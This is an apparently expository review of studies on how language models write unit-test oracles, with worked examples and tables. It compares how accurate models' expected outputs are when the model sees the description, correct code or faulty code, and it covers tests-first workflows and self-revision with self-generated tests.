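Haroon and colleagues treat the change as a new requirement, so they count this as a failure to read the code and attribute it to patterns the model learned in training. But if the change is a bug, the same test reveals it. A loop that stops one item short looks like a bug to most programmers, and a model could have inferred the intended behavior from the rest of the program without remembering the original. The experiment cannot distinguish memory from inference. Either would work best on short, familiar programs, which may be why a fifth of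 these models' tests contradicted the code, while Zhao's models seldom wrote such tests for library methods.

The same study found that the average pass rate fell from 100% to 79% even when an edit left the program's behaviour unchanged, such as adding an empty `else` or a misleading variable name. Selection probably explains some of that fall, because the researchers kept only programs whose first test suite had passed completely, and a second suite written for the same unchanged program would not always pass completely.

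In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) report that showing a model more of the buggy code helped it write accurate oracles, which seems to contradict the other findings. They took 36 recent Java bugs, removed the assertions from the developers' bug-exposing tests, and had StarCoder and GPT-4o-mini write new ones. They counted an oracle as accurate if it made the test reveal the bug.

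| What the model saw | Accurate | Compiled | Accurate, of those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prefix only | 40.7% | 49.4% | 83% |
| Prefix and buggy method | 40.4% | 59.2% | 68% |
| Prefix and whole buggy class | 53.6% | 76.3% | 70% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, resolves most of the contradiction. The models could see from the class which methods existed and what types they returned, so many more of their assertions compiled. Among the assertions that compiled, a smaller share were accurate when the buggy code was visible. The models may have copied the buggy behavior, although the few assertions that compile without any context may also come from easier cases.

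The models in this experiment had considerable help from inputs already known to expose the bug and from the developers' test names, such as `testCopyConstructor_noSideEffectOnAttributes` for a constructor that should make an independent copy of an object. But good inputs do not guarantee good oracles. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), which covers five models including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, reports that test suites detected at most about 30% of faults, even with fault-triggering inputs and an explicit description of the intended behaviour.

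### When the code is right

If the code is correct, the model's habit of following it is useful. In one part of their study, Konstantinou and colleagues had models write assertions for correct code. Giving the models the documentation and the whole class as well as the method raised the share of assertions that passed from 65% to 77% for GPT-4o-mini and from 65% to 76% for DeepSeek V3. Code also shows behavior that the description leaves unspecified, such as the price of an empty basket. If the shop has charged 5 for an empty basket for years and other programs depend on that price, a test that checks for it is worth having. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend generated tests for protecting mature code against later changes, but warn that on immature code they are likely to reinforce existing errors.

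Misplaced trust in such tests is harmful because they persist. Charoosaei and colleagues followed their fault-enforcing tests through each project's later pull requests for up to 14 months. Between 83% and 91% still enforced the fault at the end, and nearly all the others stopped doing so only because someone had rewritten the faulty code.

Someone who wants tests in order to judge a program does not yet know whether the program is correct. Huang's averages allow a rough estimate of when to show it to the model. Compared with giving the description alone, adding the code raises test accuracy by 1.5 points if the code is correct and lowers it by 25.3 if it is faulty, so adding it improves expected accuracy only if the chance that the code is correct exceeds 25.3/26.8, or about 94%. If the goal is to catch faults in other programs for the same task, the threshold is only about 27%, because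 correct code raises detection by 6.8 points and faulty code lowers it by 2.5. But those detection figures count only the correct tests in each suite, and a suite used for reward also contains wrong tests, which reject correct programs.

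## What happens when the model sees only the specification

A model that sees only the specification has no faulty code to copy, but more than a quarter of the tests that Huang's models wrote from descriptions alone were still wrong.

### Working out an output without running code

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DuET*, describe the task as a function *f*(*d*, *i*) that takes a problem description *d* and a test input *i* and returns the correct output. Someone with a correct program for *d* can run it on *i* and read off the answer. Someone with only the description can write a program and run that:

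*f*(*d*, *i*) = *e*(*g*(*d*), *i*)

Here *g* turns the description into a program and *e* executes it. A model that states the output directly, with no tool for running code, has to do both in its reasoning, first deciding on a rule and then applying every step of it to the input. This takes two additions, a comparison and a decision about the fee for the basket [12, 18, 21], but it can take hundreds of steps for a programming-contest problem.

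*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from contest problems, tests output prediction with and without the program. In the code-execution task, the model receives a program and an input and predicts what the program returns. In the test-output-prediction task, it receives the problem statement and an input, but no program. One example asks how many elements of a list belong to the most frequent values. In [1, 3, 3, 4, 4], 3 and 4 both appear twice, so the answer is 4. A model that has the program only needs to trace it, while a model that has only the statement must also work out that tied values all count.

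Predicting an output is therefore generally as hard as working out a correct program and executing it in one's head. But the output is easy to predict for some inputs, such as `total([100])`, which is 100. Han and colleagues point out that even a problem with a difficult solution may have such inputs.

Without a shortcut, small errors accumulate. If a model performed each step correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete 100 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. Han and colleagues saw a similar decline in GPT-4 Turbo. They had it write a solution in pseudocode (a plain-language outline) and then work through the outline step by step to predict the output. This often gave better answers than running a program the model had written when the program needed no more than about 100 steps, but it did worse on longer runs.

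### Types of wrong expected output

The delivery-fee function can illustrate the main types of error:

| Type of error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation | `total([12, 18, 21]) == 46` | The prices sum to 51, so there is no fee |
| Misread boundary | `total([20, 30]) == 55` | The shop waives the fee at exactly 50 |
| Ambiguous specification | `total([]) == 0` | The specification does not settle the price of an empty basket, and the reference returns 5 |
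| Forbidden input | `total([-10]) == 0` | A price cannot be negative, so no answer is correct |
| Wrong format or exception | `total([20, 30]) == "50.00"` | The function returns a number, not text |

A model can miscalculate even when it has understood the problem. In one of Han's examples, GPT-4 Turbo had to find the smallest number of digits to delete from 2245047 to leave a number divisible by 25. It wrote a correct outline, which stated that such numbers end in 00, 25, 50 or 75. But when following the outline, it treated 2245047 as ending in two zeros instead of 47, and concluded that no deletions were necessary. The right answer is two, which leaves 22450. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) identifies nine categories of mistakes that models make when tracing code, including arithmetic slips, taking the wrong part of a list, misreading the input, and reasoning correctly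 but then reporting a different final answer.

*Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy* (2024) lists six categories of error. One covers off-by-one and range errors, where misread boundaries belong. Another covers tests that contradict the description because the model overlooked part of it.

Errors are harder to classify when the specification is ambiguous, because a reasonable test can still fail. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) gives the causes of 100 invalid tests sampled from two collections of Python problems. Most often, in 28 tests, the model expected behaviour the specification had not requested. Another 19 tests called the wrong function or library, 15 misunderstood the described logic, 7 violated a stated input constraint, and 7 had the wrong output format. Some of the 28 might have passed on a different implementation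 that also met the specification, so the number of errors of this type that a researcher finds depends partly on the reference solution.

Invalid inputs are most likely when the rules for inputs are complicated. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) describes a problem in which every input had to be a particular kind of connected graph. None of the test-generation methods in the study produced a valid input for it.

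Format errors can be numerous but easy to fix. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote tests for specifications in Alloy, a formal modelling language. Of its 30 invalid tests, 11 contained the same mistake in the notation for an empty relation, which a short script could correct. Another 14 did not match the oracle, and 5 violated requirements stated in the prompt.

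Wrong expected outputs seem to be much more common than bad inputs. *Nexus* (2025) reports a manual analysis of the incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano wrote from descriptions in seven benchmarks. In six of the benchmarks, between 80% and 91% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had an invalid or flawed input. The samples may have been small, since percentages such as 11.11% and 9.38% match simple fractions (1/9 and 3/32).

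### Error rates of the early models

*DeCon* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined assertions by four early models: CodeGen, InCoder, Codex and GPT-3.5. Each model produced 100 samples for each of HumanEval's 164 problems, and together they wrote 318,090 assertions. The paper classes 62.4% of these as wrong, counting the 54.1% that ran but failed on the reference solution and the 8.3% that could not run. Most of the assertions that could not run were duplicates, and after deduplication their share fell below 0.5%.

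The pooled figure hides large differences between the models. Among distinct assertions that ran, 81% of InCoder's were wrong, compared with 42% of GPT-3.5's, and InCoder wrote almost half of the total. (These shares come from the counts that the paper uses to evaluate its filter for wrong assertions. The paper's text gives somewhat different shares, and appears to label the wrong assertions as correct.)

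Most HumanEval problems are short and easy. In *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators*, Li and Yuan (2024) compared them with 39 hard problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. They removed the examples from the problem descriptions so that the models couldn't copy correct answers, and kept at most five tests per problem, for a maximum of 820 tests for HumanEval and 195 for LeetCode. The table gives test accuracy when the prompt included one worked example of test writing.

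| Model | HumanEval | Hard LeetCode problems |
|---|---|---|
| StarChat | 41.1% | 12.3% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 67.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.6% | 57.9% |

Accuracy fell by 27 to 38 points on the harder problems, and most of the failures were wrong outputs rather than crashes or timeouts. GPT-4 Turbo's line coverage rose from 77% to 88%, so its inputs still exercised most of the code, but it could no longer reliably predict what the code should return.

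All the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 820 or 195, so missing tests seem to count as wrong. This would mainly lower the LeetCode score of StarChat, which often failed to write five usable tests. The LeetCode results come from only 39 problems. GPT-4 Turbo's score there has a margin of error of about 7 points if its 195 tests are treated as independent, and a wider one if errors cluster within problems.

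### Newer measurements

Li and Yuan let each model choose its own inputs, so a model could raise its score by picking easy ones. LiveCodeBench's output-prediction task avoids this by giving every model the same inputs. Han and colleagues list leaderboard scores for 442 items from contests held between May 2023 and April 2024. Llama 3 8B predicted 27.2% of the outputs correctly, the original GPT-4 54.4%, Claude 3 Opus 57.8% and GPT-4o 73.5%. GPT-4o's training data extend into that period and may include some of the problems.

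These models are all from 2023 and 2024. Han and colleagues note that the benchmark's maintainers have not updated the output-prediction task for newer models. By July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru, the public leaderboard accepted submissions only for writing code. On that task, Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on 1 September 2026, with 90.5%. Jain and colleagues found correlations above 0.88 between models' scores on the benchmark's different tasks, so current models are probably also much better than GPT-4o at predicting outputs, though a score for writing code can't be converted into an error rate for expected outputs.

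Three studies from 2026 tested newer models on related tasks. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri, 2026) compared prompts that did and didn't give the test writer the specification as a checklist of rules, keeping the number of tests, the model writing them and the procedure for repairing the code the same. With the checklist, the process produced correct code 38 percentage points more often for each of three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8). When the specification was an ordinary paragraph, the tests still caught 27 of 30 bugs, compared with 2 when the model planned its tests without the specification. Tests based on the specification also rejected correct code much less often. This is good evidence that recent models can derive useful oracles from a description, but tests can catch 27 bugs even if some of their expected values are wrong.

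In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) ran a pilot on ten real bugs from Lang, a Java project in the Defects4J collection. They examined how developers had fixed each bug, then described the intended behaviour in non-technical language, deliberately leaving in some of the ambiguity of ordinary requirements. Five models received this description and the method's name and types, but no source code or examples. Each model wrote an oracle as a Java program, and the researchers compared it with their own oracle on a set of test cases.

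| Model | Average agreement with the researchers' oracle | Bugs evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.9% | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0% | 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 83.8% | 10 |
| Gemma 3n | 70.6% | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 9 |

The oracle was a program, so the computer did the arithmetic, and the errors came from misunderstanding the requirement or from programming mistakes. The hardest case for all five models was a rule that chooses a numeric type by counting decimal digits. Ma and Eisty left out any oracle that did not compile, which is why Mistral has only nine bugs. Their own oracle agreed with the actual software on only 95.8% of cases, so some of the models' "errors" may reflect the researchers' debatable reading of the specification.

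The pilot also checked whether vague requirements led to worse oracles. GPT-5.1 rated each requirement for ambiguity and technicality on a scale from 1 to 5, and neither rating reliably predicted accuracy. Every model's oracle matched the software perfectly on a time-zone rule rated 4 for both. Accuracy was much lower on a rule about preserving whitespace, which was rated the clearest of all. The study could easily have missed a real effect, since it covered only ten requirements and a model was the only rater.

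In *QTestBench*, Terki, Innan and colleagues (2026) had five models write tests for 18 quantum-programming tasks, eight from the QHack competition and ten from Qiskit HumanEval. The models saw the task description, the outline of the required function and the benchmark's official input-output pairs, but not the reference solution. They could copy many of the expected values from these pairs, so the study is only a weak test of output prediction. Each model wrote three test suites per task, and the table shows how many suites accepted a trusted solution.

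| Model | QHack, 24 suites | Qiskit, 30 suites |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42% | 30% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 37% | 30% |

Even with official answers available, GPT-5.4's test suites rejected the trusted solution 17% of the time on QHack and 53% on Qiskit. Many of the Qiskit checkers contain few values to copy, so the models had to work out more of those tests themselves.

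Some of the rejections stem from the experiment's design. In one QHack task, a human solution passed the official checker but failed a GPT-5.4 test because two of its outputs differed from the expected values by slightly more than 0.0001, the tolerance the researchers' prompt had told the models to use. For each QHack challenge, Terki and colleagues also chose the human submission that passed the most generated tests as the trusted solution, which probably made the QHack figures too high.

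### Why the rates do not fit on one scale

These percentages measure different things, as the following table shows for the best model or models in each study:

| Study | Best result | What the percentage counts | Source of the expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-3.5, 58% | Distinct assertions that ran | The model |
| Li and Yuan | GPT-4 Turbo, 85% and 58% | Up to five tests per problem | The model |
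| Jain and colleagues | GPT-4o, 73.5% | Answers for fixed inputs | The model |
| Ma and Eisty | DeepSeek-V3, 88.9% | Test cases, averaged over bugs | A program written by the model |
| Terki and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, 96%; Claude Opus 4.6, 77% | Whole test suites | Often the benchmark |

Scoring whole suites is stricter than scoring single assertions, just as accuracy per task is stricter than accuracy per test. A 77% score for suites can therefore reflect much better work than a 77% score for assertions.

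Yu and colleagues measured GPT-3.5's accuracy on HumanEval at 58%, and Li and Yuan measured it at 74%, but their methods differed. Yu and colleagues drew 100 varied samples per problem and counted each distinct assertion once, so a correct assertion that the model repeated many times counted no more than a mistake it made once. Li and Yuan used settings that produce less varied output and kept only the first five tests. The studies may also have used different versions of GPT-3.5.

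Studies also differ in whether they count tests that cannot compile or run. Yu and colleagues' 62.4% includes assertions that cannot run, while Li and Yuan discard tests with syntax errors, and Ma and Eisty leave out oracles that do not compile. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Text-to-Testcase Generation* (2024) reports that 21.5% of its tests were incorrect, but assertion failures account for only 11.3 percentage points of that and syntax errors for another 6.9.

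The range of possible answers also affects the score. In one HumanEval problem, the function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A model that guessed would be right about half the time if true and false were equally common. A guess at the price of a basket would almost always be wrong. A benchmark with many yes-or-no functions therefore makes output prediction look easier than one with many numerical results.

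Checking a sample of a project's own tests gives a better estimate of its error rate than borrowing one of these figures. The published studies are more useful for comparisons within a single experiment, where the tasks and scoring stay the same.

### Letting the model run code

If a model is bad at arithmetic, an obvious remedy is to let it run code. Li and Yuan's system, TestChain, uses the same language model in two roles. The Designer writes a set of test inputs without predicting the outputs. The Calculator then takes one input at a time and uses a Python interpreter to work out the expected output. For up to five rounds, it runs a short piece of code and chooses the next step based on the result. It then writes the assertion.

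For the basket that caused the miscalculation, the Calculator might run:

```python
s = sum([12, 18, 21])           # 51
print(s if s >= 50 else s + 5)  # 51
```

It would then correctly write `total([12, 18, 21]) == 51`. The interpreter cannot drop a ten while adding.

On the hard LeetCode problems, TestChain raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 57.9% to 71.8%, and GPT-3.5's from 39.0% to 48.7%. To find out how much the interpreter contributed, Li and Yuan also tested a version of TestChain without it, using GPT-4 Turbo. The number of wrong tests out of 195 was:

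| Method | Wrong tests |
|---|---|
| One prompt for inputs and outputs | 82 |
| Separate prompts, no interpreter | 75 |
| Separate prompts with an interpreter | 55 |

Adding the interpreter removed 20 of the 75 errors, about 27%. This is a rough estimate of how many of the 75 were miscalculations, because running code can also help a model in other ways and can introduce new bugs. Wrong outputs were still the most common error with TestChain.

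Misreadings survive because the model writes the code that computes the answer. If it takes "50 or more" to mean "more than 50", the Calculator will run:

```python
s = sum([20, 30])               # 50
print(s if s > 50 else s + 5)   # 55
```

The interpreter executed the code correctly, but the expected value is still wrong. A reviewer may even trust the test more because the value was computed.

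Running code also exposes the test to programming mistakes. Han and colleagues describe a problem that asks for the smallest possible ordering of a list when only certain elements can swap places. GPT-4 Turbo wrote pseudocode with the right approach, but its program didn't sort the positions before putting the elements back, so the output was wrong. When the model followed the pseudocode in its reasoning instead, it handled the positions correctly.

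To compare the two approaches more generally, Han and colleagues divided a set of 76 output-prediction items by whether GPT-4 Turbo's program for the problem was correct:

| Method | Program correct | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program | 100% | 39.4% |
| Follow pseudocode by reasoning | 86.7% | 53.9% |
| Combine both by voting (DuET) | 97.3% | 51.1% |

The 100% is true by definition, since a correct program always gives the right output. A wrong program can still give the right output for some inputs, which explains the 39.4%. DuET generates ten answers by each method and picks the most common, giving extra weight to a method whose answers all agree. On the full set of 442 items, this reached 81.1% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for a vote among program outputs alone.

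Voting helps when the mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. DuET starts each attempt from new pseudocode, so a misreading that occurs in two of ten attempts will probably be outvoted. If the wording of the specification causes the same misreading in eight attempts, the wrong answer will probably win.

More accurate expected outputs are also not always better for judging code. Llama 3.1 8B predicted 46.3% of outputs correctly when it wrote programs to compute them, compared with 34.0% when it predicted them directly. But when Han and colleagues used these predictions to choose among 20 candidate solutions to easier contest problems, the top choice was correct 54.2% of the time with direct predictions and 48.6% with outputs from programs. They suspect that programs written by the same model tend to share the candidates' faults. If most candidates charge the fee on a basket worth exactly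 50, the program that computes the expected output probably charges it too, and the test then accepts the faulty candidates.

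## Whether to write the tests before or after the code

Developers often ask a coding assistant for a function and then, in the same conversation, for its unit tests. The model then has the function in its context when it chooses the expected values, and if the function is faulty, those values tend to match its wrong output. To avoid this, a developer can have the model write the tests first, or write them later in a context that doesn't contain the function.

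The order matters because it determines what the model can read at each step:

| Arrangement | Test writer sees | Code writer sees | How an error can spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first, then code | Description | Description and tests | From tests to code |
| Code first, tests in the same conversation | Description and code | Description | From code to tests |
| Code first, tests in a fresh context | Description | Description | Not directly |
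| Separate agents, with code repaired until the tests pass | Description | Description, then failing tests | From tests to code, during repair |

Suppose the model misreads "50 or more" and writes `total` with `>`. If it then writes the tests in the same conversation, it will probably give 55 as the expected result for [20, 30]. In a fresh context it has to read the sentence again, and if it reads it correctly, it will write a test with 50 as the expected result, which exposes the bug. If it writes the tests first and misreads the sentence, the wrong 55 is in its context when it writes the code. In all four arrangements, a mistake in the description itself can reach both the tests and the code.

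A fresh context helps only if it doesn't contain the code. A second agent that can open the project's files may read the function. The description must also give the function's name and arguments, or the tests may call something that doesn't exist.

*AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system in which a programmer agent writes the code and a test designer agent writes tests from the requirements without seeing the code. A script runs the tests and sends any errors back to the programmer agent, for up to five rounds. With GPT-3.5, the test designer's accuracy was 87.8% on HumanEval and 89.9% on MBPP, compared with 61.0% and 51.8% when one agent wrote the code and then the tests in the same conversation. The final programs were also correct more often (79.9% against 71.3% on HumanEval). Huang and colleagues suggest that doing two jobs distracted the single agent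 and that its own code biased its tests. The test designer's detailed instructions, which asked for ordinary, edge and large inputs, may also have helped.

### Tests written after faulty code

Konstantinou and colleagues examined the effect of the code more directly in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They used tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 harder Python tasks that draw on 139 libraries. The models wrote ten solutions to each task, at a setting that encourages variety. The researchers discarded solutions that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. From the remaining wrong solutions to each task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests. The faulty `total` would be typical of the solutions they kept, since it runs normally and is wrong only at the threshold.

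The researchers imitated a single conversation by asking the model for code, inserting the faulty program as its reply, and then asking for tests. For comparison, they asked for tests in a new conversation that contained only the task description. In both cases the model could repair tests that didn't compile, but it didn't revise an assertion just because the program failed it.

Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. The next table shows the drop in detection from the description-only result, in percentage points, for this arrangement and four others that also showed the model the code.

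| Model | Same conversation | New conversation with description and code | Summary first | Chain of thought | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.8 | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17.7 | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.6 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
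| Average | 12.7 | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 |

(The averages come from the rows above. The paper's own summary gives 11.7 for the same conversation and 13.4 for chain of thought.)

Pasting the faulty code into a new conversation lowered detection about as much as leaving it in the old one, so the drop seems to come from the code being visible rather than from the model having "written" it. Removing the description and leaving only the code lowered detection by just another 1.9 points on average, a difference that was not statistically significant for any model.

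The last three columns show prompts that other researchers had proposed for improving generated tests or code. In the first, the model summarises the code before writing tests. In the second, chain of thought, it reasons about the expected behaviour first. In the third, self-verification, it writes tests and then answers questions designed to uncover mistakes in them. None of these eliminated the gap, probably because the extra steps start from the same faulty code. If a model summarises `total` as "waives the fee when the sum exceeds 50", the summary contains the bug, and checking a test against it later will confirm the wrong value.

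The number of tests doesn't explain the gap either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with self-verification and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the smaller set detected more faults. GPT-5-mini wrote fewer tests from the description than in any other arrangement. Line coverage was high almost everywhere and had no consistent relationship with fault detection.

Suites written from the description detected the most faults, even though they often triggered the fewest. Models that could see the code were apparently at least as good at finding inputs that made it misbehave, but then asserted the wrong output. Konstantinou's team reached this explanation by ruling out the others and did not check the assertions directly.

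The researchers also repeated the experiment on MBPP with descriptions that were less complete, more vaguely worded or formatted differently. Tests written from these weakened descriptions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from both the original description and the faulty code. For some models, a weakened description worked better than the original. But MBPP consists of short, introductory problems, and a model can often guess their intended behaviour from a few words, whereas it could not guess a shop's delivery threshold.

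Because the researchers kept only faulty programs, the 11-point difference measures the harm done when the code contains a subtle fault. In the study by Huang and colleagues that compared five prompts, the faults were chosen at random and the loss was smaller. Adding the faulty program to the description lowered detection of its fault from 69% to 63%. Many tests in a suite can catch an obvious fault, whereas catching a subtle one may depend on a single assertion. Detection rates also leave out some of the harm done by a bad suite, because one fault-revealing test is enough to count as a success even if other tests in the suite would reject a correct program.

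### How often the code would have to be right

A tester who doesn't know whether the code is correct has to weigh this harm against the benefit of showing correct code. Huang and colleagues' averages imply that showing the code raises test accuracy only if the code is right more than about 94% of the time. That threshold is the accuracy lost by showing faulty code instead of no code (25.3 points) divided by the difference in accuracy between showing correct code and showing faulty code (26.8 points). If the code were right 80% of the time, showing it would lower expected accuracy from 72.4% to 68.5%.

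The threshold is sensitive to the small gain from correct code, which varies a lot between models and problem collections. The same calculation on parts of Huang's data gives:

| Part of the data | Description only | With correct code | With faulty code | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, all models | 78.3% | 80.4% | 57.1% | 91% |
| MBPP, all models | 71.9% | 75.4% | 46.3% | 88% |
| APPS, all models | 67.1% | 66.0% | 37.9% | None |
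| GPT-4, all collections | 75.0% | 83.3% | 64.9% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, all collections | 66.3% | 75.2% | 49.9% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, all collections | 79.3% | 83.4% | 62.9% | 80% |

On APPS, even correct code lowered the average slightly, so there is no threshold above which showing it helps. The same is true of four of the 11 models, three of them small open ones. GPT-4 gained more from correct code and lost less from faulty code, so showing it the code would help if the code were right a little more than half the time. The 94% is therefore a poor guide to any particular model. The models are all from 2023 and 2024, and a current model's threshold could be higher or lower.

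The threshold also depends on what the tests are for. When a task was counted as correct only if all its tests were, models did better on all three collections with the description alone than with the description and correct code. By that measure, showing the code was never worthwhile, and the measure matters if a single wrong assertion can deny a correct program its reward. The threshold may be somewhat lower for a model's own code, which Huang's team found about half as misleading as other code. If the 26.8-point gap between correct and faulty code shrank by half and the gain from correct code stayed at 1.5 points, the threshold would be 89%.

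The calculation also assumes that the gain and loss are the same on every task. But a model's code is most likely to be wrong on difficult tasks, where seeing the code may have a different effect.

AgentCoder offers a rough check of Huang's averages. Before any repair, GPT-3.5's programs were correct 61.0% of the time on HumanEval and 47.9% on MBPP, well below the average threshold. Huang's averages predict that hiding such code from the test writer would raise test accuracy by about 9 points on HumanEval and 12 on MBPP. The actual differences were in the same direction but much larger, at 27 and 38 points, so most of AgentCoder's advantage must have come from something other than the effect Huang's team measured, perhaps the instructions to the test designer.

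### When the model misreads the description twice

Hiding the code prevents copying, but the model may still misread "50 or more" the same way in both sessions, as in the delivery-fee example.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) reports that when a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs of its tests, its solutions passed them up to 40% more often than they passed the benchmark's tests. When the model wrote random inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, its solutions passed at most 5% more often. This suggests that wrong expected outputs caused much of the higher pass rate, although the inputs also differed between the two conditions, and the random ones may have been harder to pass. The model's own tests caught some of its errors, but its solutions to one problem could pass them despite failing the benchmark's tests completely.

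Separate attempts can also produce the same wrong guess. Haeri had a model write tests from a short description of a function that converts positive integers to spreadsheet column names. In all three independent runs, the model tested the number 0 and expected an error, while the trusted program returned empty text. The full specification didn't cover 0, so the model had invented the same requirement three times. In another part of the study, eight independent test suites written without the full rules together caught far fewer bugs than one suite written with them. Repeating the request in fresh contexts could not supply information missing from the description.

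Larger experiments have measured shared errors between programs. They don't involve generated tests, but the comparison is useful because choosing expected outputs from a description is much like implementing the description a second time. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, they should both fail an average of

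*F*₁*F*₂/*T*

of the tests. Two programs that each fail 3 out of 10 should therefore have 0.9 failures in common. In the study, the overlap exceeded the expected number by 2.04 standard deviations on average, which in this example would mean about 2.3 common failures. On edge cases, where the threshold bug would belong, the excess was 3.39 standard deviations. Some of this overlap occurs simply because certain inputs are harder than others, but a difficult input can mislead a test writer for the same reason.

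Nogueira and colleagues also found that programs from the same model had more failures in common than programs from different models, especially on edge cases. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. When five programs voted on each test, voting achieved 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, or 24% if all five came from the same model. Having a different model write the tests should therefore reduce shared errors without eliminating them.

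People also make the same errors as each other. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities implement the same specification for a missile-defence program without communicating, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, running 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification. Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures to 131, from 387 for a single program.

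None of these experiments measured how often a wrong expected value matches the wrong output of a program that the same model wrote separately, which would measure the shop's problem directly. Given their results, such matches are probably common at boundaries and where the description is unclear. If the description is wrong, neither a fresh context nor a different model will help. When Haeri added a rule to each of five specifications that defined a bug as correct behavior, 15 of the 87 resulting tests had wrong expected values.

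### Code that follows a wrong test

Writing tests first keeps bugs in the code from influencing the tests, but a wrong test can then lead the model to break correct code. Suppose the model writes a correct function, but a test wrongly expects 55 for [20, 30]. When told that the function returned 50, the model can make the test pass by changing `>=` to `>`, which introduces a bug.

Haeri observed this with a function that formats durations. The short description didn't mention that units with a value of zero should be left out, so the tests expected "1h 0m 0s" where the right answer was "1h". The model then changed the code to match the tests. All of the final programs were correct when the test writer had the full rules, but none were with the short description.

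*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on standard benchmarks. For each problem, four models each wrote a program and wrote ten tests from the description alone. If the program failed a test, the model saw the input, the expected output and the actual output, and revised the program. The table shows the share of correct programs on HumanEval+ before and after two rounds of revision.

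| Model | Before revision | After revision with benchmark tests | After revision with the model's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% |

Revising programs with the models' own tests made every model's results worse, while revising with the benchmark's tests improved them, partly because those tests also counted toward the score. Between 77% and 90% of the expected outputs in the models' tests were correct, but only 44% to 59% of the test suites had no wrong outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs were correct 89% of the time before revision, but 43% of its HumanEval test suites contained a wrong output. If errors in its programs and tests were independent, a correct program would fail its tests on about 38% of problems and an incorrect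 one on at most 11%, so most requests for revision would concern correct code.

Revision can be worthwhile when the code is wrong more often. On medium-difficulty LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-4o's share of correct programs rose from 33.1% to 40.0% when it was told only that its program had failed. AgentCoder's repair loop also helped GPT-3.5, whose first programs were often wrong. But Llama 3 70B solved only 30.2% of the LiveCodeBench problems at first and still got worse with revision, so frequent bugs don't make revision worthwhile if the tests are unreliable.

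The amount of detail in the feedback also matters. After two rounds of feedback on LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score was unchanged at 55.8% when the feedback reported only that a program had failed, but fell to 49.3% when it also included the expected outputs. Chen and colleagues then withheld both the verdict and the expected output, and instead showed the models the values of the program's variables as it ran on each test input. With this feedback, all four models improved on LiveCodeBench by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

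## Choosing between harder inputs and correct expected outputs

Inputs that expose faults tend to be ones whose outputs are hard to predict. Easy baskets such as [100] give a model high test accuracy but never trigger the fault at the threshold. The basket [20, 30] does trigger it, but the model has to apply the rule for a sum of exactly 50 correctly. Faults tend to survive at such points because the rule is easy to get wrong there, and whoever writes the test can get it wrong too.

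This is only a tendency. The basket [4, 7, 13, 9, 6, 11] also sums to 50 and triggers the same fault, but calculating its total takes five additions instead of one.

### Attack rate and output accuracy

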